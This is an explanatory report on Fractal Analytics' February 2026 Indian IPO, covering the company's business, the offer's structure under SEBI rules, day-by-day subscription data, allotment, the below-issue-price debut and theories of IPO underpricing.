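# Fractal Analytics' February 2026 IPO: the bidding, the below-issue-price debut, and demand for AI listings in India

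## What was Fractal selling, and how does an Indian IPO work?

Fractal Analytics is a Mumbai company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) and data-analysis systems for large corporations. In February 2026 it held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and on 16 February the shares began trading on India's two main exchanges, the National Stock Exchange and BSE. Buyers in the offer had paid ₹900 a share, but the shares opened at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange. Brokers and news outlets had presented Fractal as the first AI company to reach the Indian stock market, so the weak opening could be taken as a sign that Indian investors don't much want AI shares. Whether it was depends partly on what the company does and how Indian rules divide an offer among bidders.

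### The company

Fractal began in March 2000. Two of its founders, Srikanth Velamakanni and Pranay Agrawal, still sit on the board, and Velamakanni is group chief executive. The company had 5,722 employees in September 2025, according to Fractal Analytics' *In the Nature of Abridged Prospectus* (2026), the short version of the offer document that bidders receive. Most of its work is helping big companies use data to make recurring commercial decisions, such as what to charge, how much demand to expect and how to run a supply chain.

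Fractal's clients include Citibank, Costco, Mars, Nestlé and Philips, according to ICICI Securities' *Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026), a broker's research note. Fractal keeps a list of large companies to pursue, which it calls "Must Win Clients". They have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, a market value above $20 billion, or more than 30 million customers. Fractal served 122 of them in September 2025, and they accounted for about 80% of revenue in its main segment.

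As a result, Fractal depends heavily on a few clients. In the six months to September 2025, the ten largest accounted for 54.2% of the main segment's revenue and the twenty largest for 72.2%. The top-ten share was 51.1% in the year to March 2023, so it has not fallen as the company has grown. ICICI Securities put the largest client's share at 8.2%, and noted that relationships with the top ten had lasted more than eight years on average, though some clients had reduced their spending. The United States supplied 65% of revenue in FY25 (the Indian financial year that ended on 31 March 2025) and India only 8%, so the business relied mostly on American corporate spending.

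Fractal reports its results in two segments, Fractal.ai and Fractal Alpha. Fractal.ai brought in ₹2,704 crore of the company's ₹2,765 crore revenue in FY25 (₹1 crore is ten million rupees, or about $110,000 at the time of the IPO). It sells services and software products, most of which run on Cogentiq, a platform of ready-made tools, connectors and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) from which clients can assemble their own systems. Fractal Alpha is a group of separately run AI businesses that Fractal started or bought. They sell subscriptions and licences, and in FY25 they lost ₹28 crore on revenue of ₹64 crore.

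Because Fractal.ai mixes services and products, the segment figures don't show how much of the company is software. Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the products business, including Cogentiq, made up 4% of revenue, with sales running at a little over ₹150 crore a year. This implies that the other 96% came from services, which is consistent with employee pay and benefits equalling 72.5% of revenue in FY25.

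A services firm usually has to hire many more people to double its sales, while a software firm can sell the same product again at little extra cost. ICICI Securities' optimistic case for Fractal depended on a gradual shift toward higher-margin platform income, which was still only 4% of revenue.

Fractal builds some AI models of its own. It has a text-to-image model, a family of medical models, and an open reasoning model called Fathom-R1-14B, which it made for $499 by further training an existing model from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Fractal spent 5.8% of its revenue on research and development in FY25. The models show technical skill, but clients mainly pay Fractal to apply AI to their problems.

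The label "India's first pure-play AI listing" combines two claims that circulated separately. A pure play is a company whose whole business lies in one field, and ICICI Securities called Fractal India's leading "pure-play" company in enterprise data, analytics and AI. The claim to be first appeared when Fractal filed its draft prospectus in August 2025. Outlook Business' *Fractal Files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* described it as the country's first AI-focused company to head for the public markets, and *Fractal Analytics files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* (2025), from the large stockbroker Zerodha, said it was aiming to become India's first listed AI company. Fractal told investors that no listed company, in India or elsewhere, had a similar business model. The label fits well enough if an AI company is one that makes its money by applying AI for others, but it describes only about 4% of the business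 if an AI company has to sell its own AI software.

### The offer

Investors bought 31,523,948 shares for ₹2,833.9 crore, according to the allotment notice that Fractal Analytics (2026) published on 13 February. *Latham Advises Fractal Analytics on US$314 Million IPO* (2026), from the company's law firm, Latham & Watkins, gives the total as $314 million. The shares made up about 18% of the company after the IPO. Fractal had earlier planned a ₹4,900 crore offer but cut it by 42%, as IndianStartupNews' *AI firm Fractal Analytics slashes IPO size* reported.

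Of the ₹2,833.9 crore raised, ₹1,023.5 crore came from a fresh issue of new shares and went to Fractal. The other ₹1,810.4 crore, nearly two-thirds of the total, came from an offer for sale, in which existing shareholders sell their own shares and keep the proceeds. The largest sellers were affiliates of Apax and TPG, private equity firms, which buy stakes in companies to sell them later at a profit.

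| Seller | Shares sold | Proceeds (₹ crore) | Part of holding sold | Average cost per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinag Bidco (Apax) | 9,787,777 | 880.9 | 31% | ₹173 |
| TPG Fett Holdings (TPG) | 5,000,000 | 450.0 | 12% | ₹642 |
| GLM Family Trust | 5,000,000 | 450.0 | 19% | Received as a gift |
| Satya Kumari and Rao Venkateswara Remala | 327,777 | 29.5 | 62% | ₹2 |

At ₹900 a share, Apax was selling for about five times what it had paid, and TPG for 1.4 times. The three big sellers each kept more than two-thirds of their shares, and neither Velamakanni nor Agrawal sold any, which weakens any suspicion that insiders were getting out.

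Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics IPO* lists the planned uses of the new money. The largest amount, ₹355.1 crore, was for research, development, sales and marketing at Fractal Alpha, the small loss-making segment. Fractal set aside ₹264.9 crore to repay its American subsidiary's borrowings, ₹121.1 crore for new offices in India and ₹57.1 crore for laptops. The remaining ₹225.3 crore was for acquisitions it had not yet identified and for general purposes.

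### From price band to listing

Most large Indian IPOs use book building, a kind of auction. Investors bid for a number of shares at a price within a band, and the company and its bankers then set one price for everybody. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, writes the rules.

The company announces its price band at least two working days before bidding opens. Fractal's ran from ₹857 to ₹900. Under the regulation as Tax Management India reproduces it, the top of a band must be between 105% and 120% of the bottom. Since 105% of ₹857 is ₹899.85, Fractal chose almost the narrowest band the law allows. SEBI introduced the 5% minimum because bands had become very narrow. Their average width fell from 8.4% in 2010 to 1.75% in 2021, and some were only ₹1 wide, according to SEBI's December 2021 memo, *Review of book building framework for public issues*. The regulator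 worried that companies were passing off fixed-price sales as auctions. Even a 5% band leaves bidders little room to express doubt through price. An investor who thought Fractal was worth ₹750 a share could only stay away, so weak demand in an Indian IPO shows up mainly in the number of shares bid for.

The first shares go to anchor investors, institutions that commit on the working day before public bidding opens. For Fractal that was Friday 6 February. The company and its bankers are free to choose which anchors get shares and how many, with a minimum of ₹5 crore each. They may give anchors up to 60% of the quota for institutions, and must reserve 40% of the anchor portion for Indian mutual funds, life insurers and pension funds. The system is meant to build confidence among other investors, help find a price and provide stability, according to SEBI's *Amendment to Securities and Exchange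 Board of India*, a 2025 memo to the regulator's board.

Fractal used the full 60%. Anchors took 13,869,499 shares at ₹900, so 44% of the whole offer had buyers before the public could bid. In return for early access, anchors accept a lock-in, a period when they may not sell. It lasts 30 days after allotment for half of their shares and 90 days for the other half. Zerodha's schedule listed the end dates as 14 March and 13 May 2026.

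Public bidding must stay open for at least three working days, and Fractal's ran from Monday 9 to Wednesday 11 February. Investors bid in lots of 16 shares, so the smallest bid at the top price was ₹14,400. Bidders outside the anchor group don't pay up front. Instead, the bank blocks the money in the bidder's account until allotment, then transfers the cost of any shares the bidder receives and releases the rest. SEBI's master circular on share issues (2026) sets out this procedure. Small investors can also bid "at cut-off", which means they agree in advance to pay whatever final price is set.

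Each class of bidder competes only for its own quota. The percentages below are of the net offer, which excludes the shares Fractal set aside for its employees.

| Class of bidder | Part of net offer | Shares reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor investors | 45% | 13,869,499 |
| Other qualified institutional buyers (mutual funds, insurers, banks, foreign funds) | 30% | 9,246,334 |
| Non-institutional investors bidding above ₹10 lakh (₹1 million) | 10% | 3,082,111 |
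| Non-institutional investors bidding from ₹2 lakh to ₹10 lakh | 5% | 1,541,055 |
| Retail investors (individuals bidding up to ₹2 lakh) | 10% | 3,082,110 |
| Employees, at a discount of ₹85 | Outside the net offer | 736,196 |

The ₹2 lakh limit on retail bids allows up to 13 lots, which cost ₹187,200. A fourteenth lot raises the bid to ₹201,600 and puts the bidder in the non-institutional class, which consists mainly of wealthy individuals and companies.

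Institutions had 75% of the net offer, non-institutional investors 15% and retail investors 10%. Under the standard Indian split, institutions get at most 50%, non-institutional investors at least 15% and retail investors at least 35%. That split applies to companies that satisfy Regulation 6(1) of SEBI's share-issue rules, which requires minimum levels of assets and net worth and an average operating profit of at least ₹15 crore over the previous three years. Fractal Analytics disclosed that it had not met the profit test in Regulation 6(1)(b), so it had to use Regulation 6(2), the route for companies that do not satisfy Regulation 6(1).

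The accounts show why. Before tax and exceptional items, Fractal lost ₹210.5 crore in FY23 and ₹25 crore in FY24, then earned ₹211 crore in FY25. Its reported net profit of ₹194 crore for FY23 included a one-off gain of more than ₹500 crore, which doesn't count toward a test of operating profit. On this record, Fractal seems to have only recently started making money from its ordinary business.

SEBI reasoned in the 2021 memo that riskier issues should expose small investors less and give institutions a bigger role. It added that companies may find the arrangement convenient, since selling to a modest number of institutions takes less effort than marketing to the public. The arrangement affects how to interpret the bidding as a measure of demand in two ways.

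At ₹900 a share, Fractal's retail quota was worth only about ₹277 crore, compared with about ₹971 crore under the standard 35% quota. The usual measure of demand is the subscription multiple, the number of shares bid for divided by the number on offer, normally excluding the anchor portion. Because Fractal's retail quota was so small, a retail multiple of one represents less than a third of the money it would have under the standard quota.

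Regulation 6(2) also gives institutions something close to a veto. Other classes of investor can buy shares that employees or wealthy individuals do not take, but they cannot fill the institutional quota. If Fractal had placed less than 75% of the net offer with institutions, it would have had to refund everyone.

Once bidding closes, the registrar, a firm that processes the applications, allocates the shares. Institutions in an oversubscribed quota receive shares in proportion to their bids. Retail investors each get one lot if there are enough lots, and otherwise a draw decides who gets one. Fractal finalised its allotment on Thursday 12 February, and the shares reached buyers' accounts on Friday. Trading began on Monday 16 February, the third working day after bidding closed, which is the deadline under SEBI's rules, down from six working days previously.

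### The grey market

Before a company's shares start trading on the exchange, Indian newspapers and brokers often quote a grey market premium, which is how far above or below the issue price people are trading the shares unofficially. These deals are private, rest largely on trust and go through unregistered dealers, according to Upstox, an online broker. SEBI does not recognise the market, and no Indian securities law defines it, according to *Grey Market IPO Trading in India* from CARCIL, a law-school research centre.

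The main problem with the quotes is that they are based on very little trading. A handful of dealers make the market, and someone who wants an IPO to look popular can move the premium with very little money, as another broker, Rupeezy, warns in *What is grey market premium (GMP), and should I rely on it?*. A quote can also become outdated between the last unofficial trade and the morning of the listing. PL Capital's *Grey Market Premiums Are Misleading Investors* (November 2025) cites three recent IPOs (NSDL, Orkla India and Tata Capital) whose shares listed far below the prices their premiums implied.

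Three misses picked out by a brokerage don't show how often the grey market premium is wrong, and some researchers treat it as informative. *Digital Adoption and Price Discovery in Shadows*, a study of 1,155 Indian IPOs between 2016 and 2025, examines what drives grey market prices and how they relate to how underpriced shares are at issue. SEBI seems to have concluded that the demand for early trading is real. By August 2025 it was preparing a regulated platform for trades between allotment and listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Will SEBI’s New ‘When-Listed’ System Reduce Grey Market Risks For IPO Investors?* (2025).

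Zerodha relayed media reports of a ₹5 premium for Fractal and told customers in the same paragraph that the metric was unreliable. Taken literally, the premium implied a first trade near ₹905. In a market this thin, a premium of about half a percent is hard to tell from none.

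## Who bid for the shares, and when?

Most of the bids for Fractal's shares came on the last of the three days of bidding. At 11:18 that morning, investors had bid for about a quarter of the shares on offer. By the close that afternoon, they had bid for 2.66 times the shares on offer, and 50 institutions accounted for about 82% of the total. Anyone could follow demand almost hour by hour, because the National Stock Exchange and BSE publish bids by investor class while an IPO is open.

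### The anchor round

On the Friday before public bidding opened, 41 anchor investors paid ₹1,248 crore for 13,869,499 shares, nearly all of the 14,495,040 they had bid for, according to Fractal Analytics. Bankers usually sound out anchors beforehand, so I wouldn't read the close match between bids and shares as weak interest.

Mutual funds bought 38% of the anchor shares (₹475 crore), foreign portfolio investors 34% (₹426 crore) and insurers 20% (₹251 crore). Most of the rest went to alternative investment funds, which are private pools of capital. Mutual funds bought slightly more than the third of the anchor portion that the rules reserved for Indian mutual funds, and insurers bought about three times the 6.67% reserved for life insurers and pension funds.

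The domestic anchor investors included the mutual funds of SBI, ICICI Prudential, Motilal Oswal and UTI, and the insurers LIC, HDFC Life and SBI Life (Outlook Business, *Fractal Analytics Mobilises ₹1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors*, 2026). According to Manchanada's *Fractal raises Rs 1,248 Cr from anchor investors ahead of IPO* (2026), SBI Small Cap Fund and LIC were among the largest domestic anchors, and the foreign anchors included Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Amundi, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Allspring. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs companies were also two of the four banks managing the IPO, so their purchases are somewhat weaker evidence of outside interest than the other anchors' are.

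Press reports differ on the number of anchor investors. Some gave 52, which was the number of applications. Arihant Capital's *Fractal Analytics IPO ends with 2.66 times subscription* (2026) gave 22 anchors and ₹474.99 crore. These figures match the mutual funds alone, which bid through 22 schemes from 11 fund houses.

### Three days of public bidding

When public bidding opened on Monday, small investors did most of the bidding. Rediff's *Fractal Analytics IPO: Muted Response on Day 1* (2026) reported that they had bid for 35% of their quota by the evening. By Tuesday evening they had bid for 60%, while institutions had bid for only 2% of theirs. Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO GMP Slides Further* (2026) called the response "cold" and reported little change by late Wednesday morning.

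The institutions came in next, bidding for more than twice their quota by about 1:30 pm, according to Daily Excelsior's *Fractal Analytics IPO got fully subscribed* (2026), and nearly four times their quota by 3:15 pm, according to Business Today's *Fractal Analytics IPO* (2026). The table gives the subscription multiple for each class, excluding anchor investors.

| Time of count | Shares bid for | Institutions | Non-institutional | Retail | Employees | Overall |
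|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 February, close | 1,580,336 | Under 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.35 | Not reported | 0.09 |
| Tuesday 10 February, close | 3,640,320 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wednesday 11 February, 11:18 am | About 4.5 million | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wednesday, about 1:30 pm | 27,167,552 | 2.27 | 0.47 | 0.79 | Not reported | 1.46 |
| Wednesday, 3:15 pm | 46,310,400 | 3.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 2.49 |
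| Wednesday, 5 pm close | 49,479,888 | 4.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 2.66 |

The figure for institutions on Monday comes from subtracting the other classes' bids from the total.

Late on the last morning, the institutions' quota was still 98% empty. Between 11:18 am and about 1:30 pm, they bid for nearly 22 million shares, worth almost ₹2,000 crore. The whole offer depended on those bids because Regulation 6(2) gave institutions a near-veto. The bankers presumably knew that orders were coming, but the public count didn't show them.

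Retail investors and wealthy individuals filled their quotas only in the last hour and three-quarters of bidding, after 3:15 pm. Employees never filled theirs, despite their discount.

A few published figures for the first two days are lower than these. Business Today reported the offer as 5% subscribed after Monday and nearly 10% after Tuesday, and 5paisa's *Fractal Analytics IPO Opens Slow, Subscribed 0.03x on Day 1* (2026) gave 3% and 9%. These figures were probably taken partway through each day. 5paisa's 9% for Tuesday matches the exchange's closing figure for Monday.

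### Which total is right?

The final exchange count was 49,479,888 bids for 18.58 million shares on offer, about 82% more than the 27.2 million bids that some accounts of the IPO give as the result. The lower figure dates from early Wednesday afternoon, when bidding had more than three hours left. DealStreetAsia's *India: Fractal Analytics's $314m IPO fully sold on final day of bidding* (2026), a Reuters report, gave 27.23 million bids as of 1:39 pm, and Samco's *Fractal Analytics IPO Fully Subscribed on Day 3* dated a nearly identical count to 1:30 pm. Both reports were accurate when they came out.

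A second discrepancy is in the final multiple, which is reported as both 2.66 and 2.81. Both are calculated from the same bids but different numbers of shares on offer. Fractal was raising a set amount of money, so a lower share price meant selling more shares. Nobody knows the final price while bidding is open, so anyone calculating the multiple has to assume one.

The exchange's figure of 18,579,360 shares matches a calculation at ₹857, the bottom of the price band. Without the ₹60 crore set aside for employees, the offer was worth ₹2,773.9 crore, or 32,367,561 shares at ₹857. The 55% not meant for anchor investors comes to 17,802,158 shares. Employees would have paid ₹772 after their discount, so their ₹60 crore would have bought another 777,202 shares, bringing the total to 18,579,360.

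IPO Premium (2026), a website that tracks new listings, used the top of the price band instead. At ₹900, the offer was 31,487,777 shares, and subtracting the anchors' 13,869,499 leaves 17,618,278. The same bids, for 49,479,888 shares, were 2.81 times that number. Fractal's notice gives 2.80, based on a slightly different count that allows for the employee discount.

| Basis | Shares bid for | Shares on offer | Multiple |
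|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange count, at ₹857 | 49,479,888 | 18,579,360 | 2.66 |
| IPO Premium, at ₹900 | 49,479,888 | 17,618,278 | 2.81 |
| Fractal's notice, at ₹900 | 49,531,328 | 17,687,806 | 2.80 |
| Fractal's notice, valid bids only | 48,979,744 | 17,687,806 | 2.77 |
| Fractal's notice, with anchors on both sides | 63,400,827 | 31,557,305 | 2.01 |

Because the shares sold at ₹900, 2.80 describes the result better than 2.66. The exchange's share count was too high even for a sale at ₹857, because the exchange treated the whole offer as a fixed sum of money. The existing shareholders were selling a fixed number of shares, which would not have grown at a lower price. These differences are small, and most reports use 2.66.

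Including the anchor investors makes a bigger difference. When their 44% of the offer is counted in both demand and supply, investors wanted about ₹5,706 crore of shares, twice the ₹2,834 crore on offer.

### Who was behind the final figure?

Institutions accounted for 40,555,344 of the 49,479,888 shares bid for in the final exchange count, or 82%. Non-institutional investors accounted for 10%, retail investors 7% and employees 1%. According to Zerodha's final figures, institutions bid for 4.18 times the shares reserved for them, non-institutional investors 1.06 times, retail investors 1.03 times and employees 0.61 times.

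Mutual funds placed most of the institutional bids. According to IPO Premium, they bid ₹2,479 crore, compared with ₹800 crore from foreign institutions and ₹371 crore from all other institutions. Mutual funds' bids made up more than half of all the money bid in the public round.

Retail bids totaled ₹299 crore, or about $33 million, which would have covered about 31% of the standard retail quota. IPO Premium counted 133,404 retail applications for the 192,197 available lots of 16 shares, so the quota filled only because some people bid for several lots.

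The non-institutional figure of 1.06 combines two groups. In Fractal's count, investors bidding more than ₹10 lakh asked for 1.24 times their quota, and those bidding between ₹2 lakh and ₹10 lakh asked for 0.86 times theirs. Everyone except the institutions bid for a total of 8.92 million shares, and the exchange's count had 8.87 million available to them, so almost all of the excess demand came from institutions.

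It is harder to say how much of the institutions' demand was real. Institutions share an oversubscribed quota in proportion to their bids, so one that wants 100 shares and expects the quota to be four times covered has a reason to bid for 400. This used to be a serious problem. Capitalmind's *Institutions = Individuals, at least in IPOs* (2010) describes a period when institutions could bid without putting down any money, and did so freely because they rarely had to pay for everything they bid for. Today they must have the full amount available, which limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Exaggerating was riskier for the first institutions to bid on Wednesday than for later ones, which could see that the quota was already covered. When the first ones bid, the quota was 2% full, so they might have received every share they asked for.

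The prices that investors bid add almost nothing, because the band was so narrow. In Fractal's breakdown of bids by price, 99.4% of the shares bid for were at ₹900 or at cut-off. Bids below ₹900 came to just 300,144 shares, about half of them at ₹857. (This breakdown totals 52,427,968 shares, more than any of the counts above, possibly because it includes bids that had no money blocked behind them.)

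### Why did the institutions wait?

In the 2000s, an institutional quota that was 2% full after two days would have been a bad sign. Khurshed, Pande and Singh, in *Subscription patterns, offer prices and the underpricing of IPOs*, collected daily bids for 143 Indian IPOs between April 2006 and March 2008, and found that institutions bid first and retail investors followed. In offers above ₹500 crore, institutions on average bid for 3.31 times their quota on the first day, when the typical retail quota was at most 3% full. The more institutions had bid by the second-to-last day, the more retail investors had bid by the end, even after allowing for the size of the offer.

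*Transparent bookbuilding, certification and initial public offerings* (Khurshed, Paleari and colleagues, 2014) described early institutional bids as a signal of quality to retail investors. India was then the only country that showed the order book live.

At the time of the first study, institutions had to put up only 10% of the money when they bid, while everyone else put up all of it. Capitalmind reported in March 2010 that institutions would also have to put up 100%. This made early bidding more expensive for them, and an early bid gets no better treatment than a late one.

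The cost is small, though. IPO Premium estimated that an institution paying 7% interest would spend ₹5.3 in interest for each Fractal share it received if its money was tied up for seven days. The institution had to put up the price of 4.41 shares to get one, because the quota was 4.41 times covered. By the same arithmetic, bidding two days earlier would have added about ₹1.5 to the cost of a ₹900 share, with no benefit in return. An institution that waits can also see what other investors are doing and react to any news.

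Interest costs probably aren't the whole explanation, because the habit seems to be much newer than the rule. Mint (2025) found that 65% to 80% of all IPO applications now arrive on the final day. Jha gives the same range in *Investor Behavior Shift* and says that bids built up more gradually before 2020. Jha puts the final day's share of institutional bids at 97% to 99%, and attributes the change to the large number of IPOs competing for money and to investors waiting to see whether others bid. Jha's article is a secondhand summary, so I treat its exact percentages with some caution.

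Fractal's institutions fit this pattern, with more than 99% of their bids coming on the last day. Institutions also bid late in the November 2025 IPO of PhysicsWallah, an education company. The offer was 16% covered at 11 am on its last day, and institutions had not bid at all, according to Motilal Oswal's *PhysicsWallah IPO receives 16% subscription on Day 3* (2025). *PhysicsWallah IPO Closes Strong at 1.81x Subscription Status Today* (Dutta, 2025) reported that the offer closed 1.81 times covered, with the institutional portion covered 2.70 times. The headlines about Fractal's muted first two days were correct, but they were very little guide to what institutions would do.

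Jha says that more than 65% of retail bids now come on the final day, but only about 42% of Fractal's did. The last-day rush was weaker than usual even though investors could see from early afternoon that institutions had filled their quota. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the slow start did reflect limited interest among retail investors.

### Who received shares?

After bidding closed, the registrar removed invalid applications and bids below ₹900, which cut the number of applications from 147,356 to 135,062. The next table gives the results from Fractal's allotment notice. The last column shows how many shares each class received for every 100 shares in its valid bids.

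| Class of bidder | Applications | Valid applications | Shares in valid bids | Shares received | Received per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, excluding anchors | 50 | 50 | 40,526,768 | 9,486,208 | 23 |
| Non-institutional, above ₹10 lakh | 2,089 | 1,980 | 3,682,480 | 3,407,556 | 93 |
| Non-institutional, ₹2 lakh to ₹10 lakh | 4,883 | 4,661 | 1,263,584 | 1,263,584 | 100 |
| Retail | 135,450 | 126,197 | 3,123,904 | 3,114,093 | 99.7 |
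| Employees | 4,884 | 2,174 | 383,008 | 383,008 | 100 |

Every valid retail application received shares without a draw. The 83% of applicants who requested a single lot got all of it, and those who requested more got at most two shares fewer than they requested. In Fractal's first count, retail bids exceeded the quota by 9%, but after rejections and a small transfer of shares that employees had not taken, bids and shares were almost equal.

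More than half of the employee applications were invalid, perhaps because some applicants weren't eligible. The valid ones covered only 52% of the employee quota. I wouldn't make too much of the shortfall, since employees already depend on the company for their salaries and many may hold stock options. The 221 employees who made the largest bid in the category, 608 shares each, bought 35% of the shares sold to employees.

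Mutual funds received 11.8 million shares from the anchor and public rounds combined, or 38% of the whole offer. That is nearly four times as many as retail investors received.

The allotment also left retail and non-institutional investors together with unfilled valid bids for only about 285,000 shares, worth some ₹26 crore. Khurshed, Pande and Singh found that large first-day price rises in Indian IPOs between 1999 and 2008 were linked much more to unmet demand from these two groups than from institutions. If that still holds, Fractal began trading with few of the buyers who most often push up a new share's price.

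## What happened on the first day of trading, and what can a first-day price show?

Fractal's shares began trading at 10 am on Monday 16 February. They opened at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange, 2.67% below the ₹900 issue price, so buyers in the offer were down ₹384 on each lot of 16 shares. By the close they were down 5.87%. That was a poor first day for an Indian IPO, though not a rare one. The fall is only partial evidence about demand, because a first-day return also depends on the price the seller chose.

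### Prices through the day

Most reports give the opening price on BSE as ₹900, including The Week's *Fractal Analytics stock ends 7 pc lower in debut trade* (2026), which is a news-agency report, Business Today, and HDFC Sky's *Fractal Analytics Lists at ₹876 on NSE, ₹900 on BSE* (2026). Samco's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing* gives ₹873. The higher figure is probably right, since Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics is off to a flat start* (2026) put BSE's high at exactly ₹900 after 15 minutes of trading. The shares opened at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange, but the gap between the exchanges had nearly closed by 10:39 am, when they traded at ₹863.00 there and ₹863.70 on BSE. The National Stock Exchange handled 94% of the day's trading.

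The table shows how the price moved there, using Upstox's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing Highlights* (2026), HDFC Sky, a Reuters report in Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics*, and exchange data for the official close.

| Time | Price (₹) | Change from ₹900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 am, open | 876.00 | −2.67% |
| 10:15 am | 880.50 | −2.17% |
| 10:39 am | 863.00 | −4.11% |
| 11:14 am | 861.25 | −4.31% |
| 1:24 pm | 855.00 | −5.00% |
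| 2:32 pm | 860.45 | −4.39% |
| About 3:30 pm, last price | 837.70 | −6.92% |
| Official close | 847.15 | −5.87% |

The highest price on the National Stock Exchange that day was ₹897.30, so nobody who had paid ₹900 could sell there without a loss. Employees, who had paid ₹815 after their discount, still had a gain at the close.

The Week and Upstox reported a closing price of ₹837.70, but Trendlyne's market-data page, *Fractal Analytics Ltd* (2026), and Negi (2026), in *Fractal Analytics Shares Slip Nearly 6% On Debut*, gave ₹847.15. Both figures are probably correct. The National Stock Exchange's official close was the average price over the last half-hour, weighted by the number of shares traded, so it could be higher than the last trade if the price was falling, and Fractal's fell by more than ₹20 in the last hour. The official close appears to be ₹847.15, because Trendlyne listed the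 shares at ₹888.25 the next day, up ₹41.10.

TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India* reported that the shares closed at ₹873.70, down 7%, but that price would be a fall of only 2.9%. The correct close seems to be ₹837.70, with two digits swapped in the report. The market value it gave, ₹148.1 billion, fits neither price but matches Reuters' figure for 11:14 that morning.

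The shares opened at ₹876, inside the price band, but officially closed about ₹10 below the band's ₹857 floor. Investors who valued them at less than ₹857 had their first chance on Monday to buy at a price they were willing to pay, and by the afternoon sellers were accepting such prices.

At BSE's closing price, Fractal was worth ₹14,572 crore, or about $1.6 billion, compared with ₹15,477 crore at the issue price. Investors traded 7.24 million shares on the two exchanges, about 4% of the company. Three-quarters of the trading on the National Stock Exchange took place before noon.

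### What does a first-day return measure?

A first-day return is the percentage difference between the issue price and a price on the first day of trading, usually the open or the close. The company and its bankers set the issue price, and traders set the market price. If Fractal had sold its shares at ₹800, its ₹876 opening price would have been a gain of 9.5%, with no change in what investors thought of the company. At an issue price of ₹857, the bottom of the band, the gain would have been 2.2%.

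A fall therefore means the issue price was higher than traders would pay that day. It doesn't show how many would have bought at a slightly lower price, or how they feel about the industry. Whether shares rise or fall on the first day depends on the issue price as well as demand, so even a popular company's shares can fall if the seller asks for too much.

### Why do most IPOs rise?

Sellers usually set the issue price below what the shares later trade for. In the United States, 9,343 IPOs between 1980 and 2025 rose by an average of 19.0% on their first day, according to Ritter's *IPOs Underpricing* (2025). Economists have proposed several reasons why sellers give up that much money.

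Kevin Rock's 1986 explanation is known as the winner's curse. Suppose half of all IPOs are worth ₹120 a share and half are worth ₹80, and only some investors can tell them apart. If every share sells for ₹100, the informed investors bid for the good offers and skip the bad ones. An uninformed investor who applies for 100 shares in one of each might get only 25 in the good offer, because informed investors are bidding for it too, and all 100 in the bad one. The investor gains ₹500 on the first and loses ₹2,000 on the second.

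Uninformed investors would soon stop bidding, so sellers who need their money have to charge less. At ₹88 a share, the gain and the loss are both ₹800, so the uninformed investor breaks even. But the average share is still worth ₹100, so IPOs as a group rise 13.6% on their first day.

The evidence for Rock's model is mixed. Coakley, Instefjord and Shen (2007) studied 562 Chinese IPOs from 1996 to 2001 that allotted shares by lottery. The median market-adjusted return was 116%, but it fell to 0.51% after they allowed for the chance of getting shares. Hanley and Wilhelm (1995), however, found that institutions failed to avoid overpriced offers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they know which ones are bad.

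Recent Indian figures resemble Rock's example. Trendlyne's *Best IPOs and Worst IPOs* covers 25 listings between 24 September and 28 October 2026 on the main board, the exchanges' section for larger companies. On average, they opened 15.0% above their issue prices. But a retail investor who applied for the same amount in each would have received most of their shares from the least popular offers. If allotments shrank in proportion to the retail subscription multiple, the average gain on the shares received was about 3.9%.

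Fractal's retail applicants received almost every share they asked for, and the price fell. In Rock's model, this is the kind of offer that uninformed investors should worry about.

Benveniste and Spindt offered a different explanation in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989). A bank pricing an IPO wants to know what its regular clients think the company is worth, but a client who thinks highly of the company has a reason to keep quiet, because saying so would raise the price. The bank therefore rewards clients who reveal good news by giving them plenty of shares below the likely trading price. The model implies that new shares will usually be underpriced and that regular clients will get priority.

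This fits India less well than the United States. Fractal's bankers had discretion over only the anchor shares, and the narrow price band capped the price at ₹900, however strong demand was.

Anchor investors still have bargaining power. Mehul Savla of RippleWave Equity Advisors, an investment bank, argues in Rediff's *IPO Listing Gains Hit 7-Year Low* (2026) that they want a lower price to make up for the lock-in. Fractal's issue price was not low enough to protect its anchors, who had lost about ₹73 crore on paper by the official close.

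### How unusual was the fall?

Fractal opened and closed below its issue price on its first day of trading. In both 2025 and 2026, about a fifth of Indian main-board IPOs opened below their issue price, and around 30% closed below it. The table compares Fractal's first day with several groups of IPOs. The FY26 figures are from Rediff, and all the others are from Trendlyne.

| Group | Number of IPOs | Gain at the open | Opened below issue price | Closed below issue price |
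|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main board, 2025 | 107 | 9.0% (mean) | 21% | 33% |
| FY26, as of early March | 99 | 4.1% (median) | At most 35% | Not reported |
| February 2026, including small-company listings | 17 | 1.5% (mean) | 29% | 53% |
| Main board, July 2026 | 13 | 12.7% (mean) | 15% | 23% |
| Main board, 2026 to 28 October | 108 | 13.6% (mean) | 21% | 30% |
| Fractal | 1 | −2.67% | Yes | Yes |

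A few very large gains pull up the averages. Ashrafi's *65% IPOs Gave Gains in 2025* reports a median gain of only 3.8%. Of that year's 108 main-board IPOs, 70 opened above the issue price, 25 below it and 13 at it. Opening returns ranged from a 64% gain for Highway Infrastructure to a 35% loss for Glottis. Gains went higher in 2026, when Tempsens opened 110% up, according to Moneycontrol's *Top IPO 2026* (2026). Fractal's opening loss was small by comparison, and its return was about six and a half percentage points below the 2025 median.

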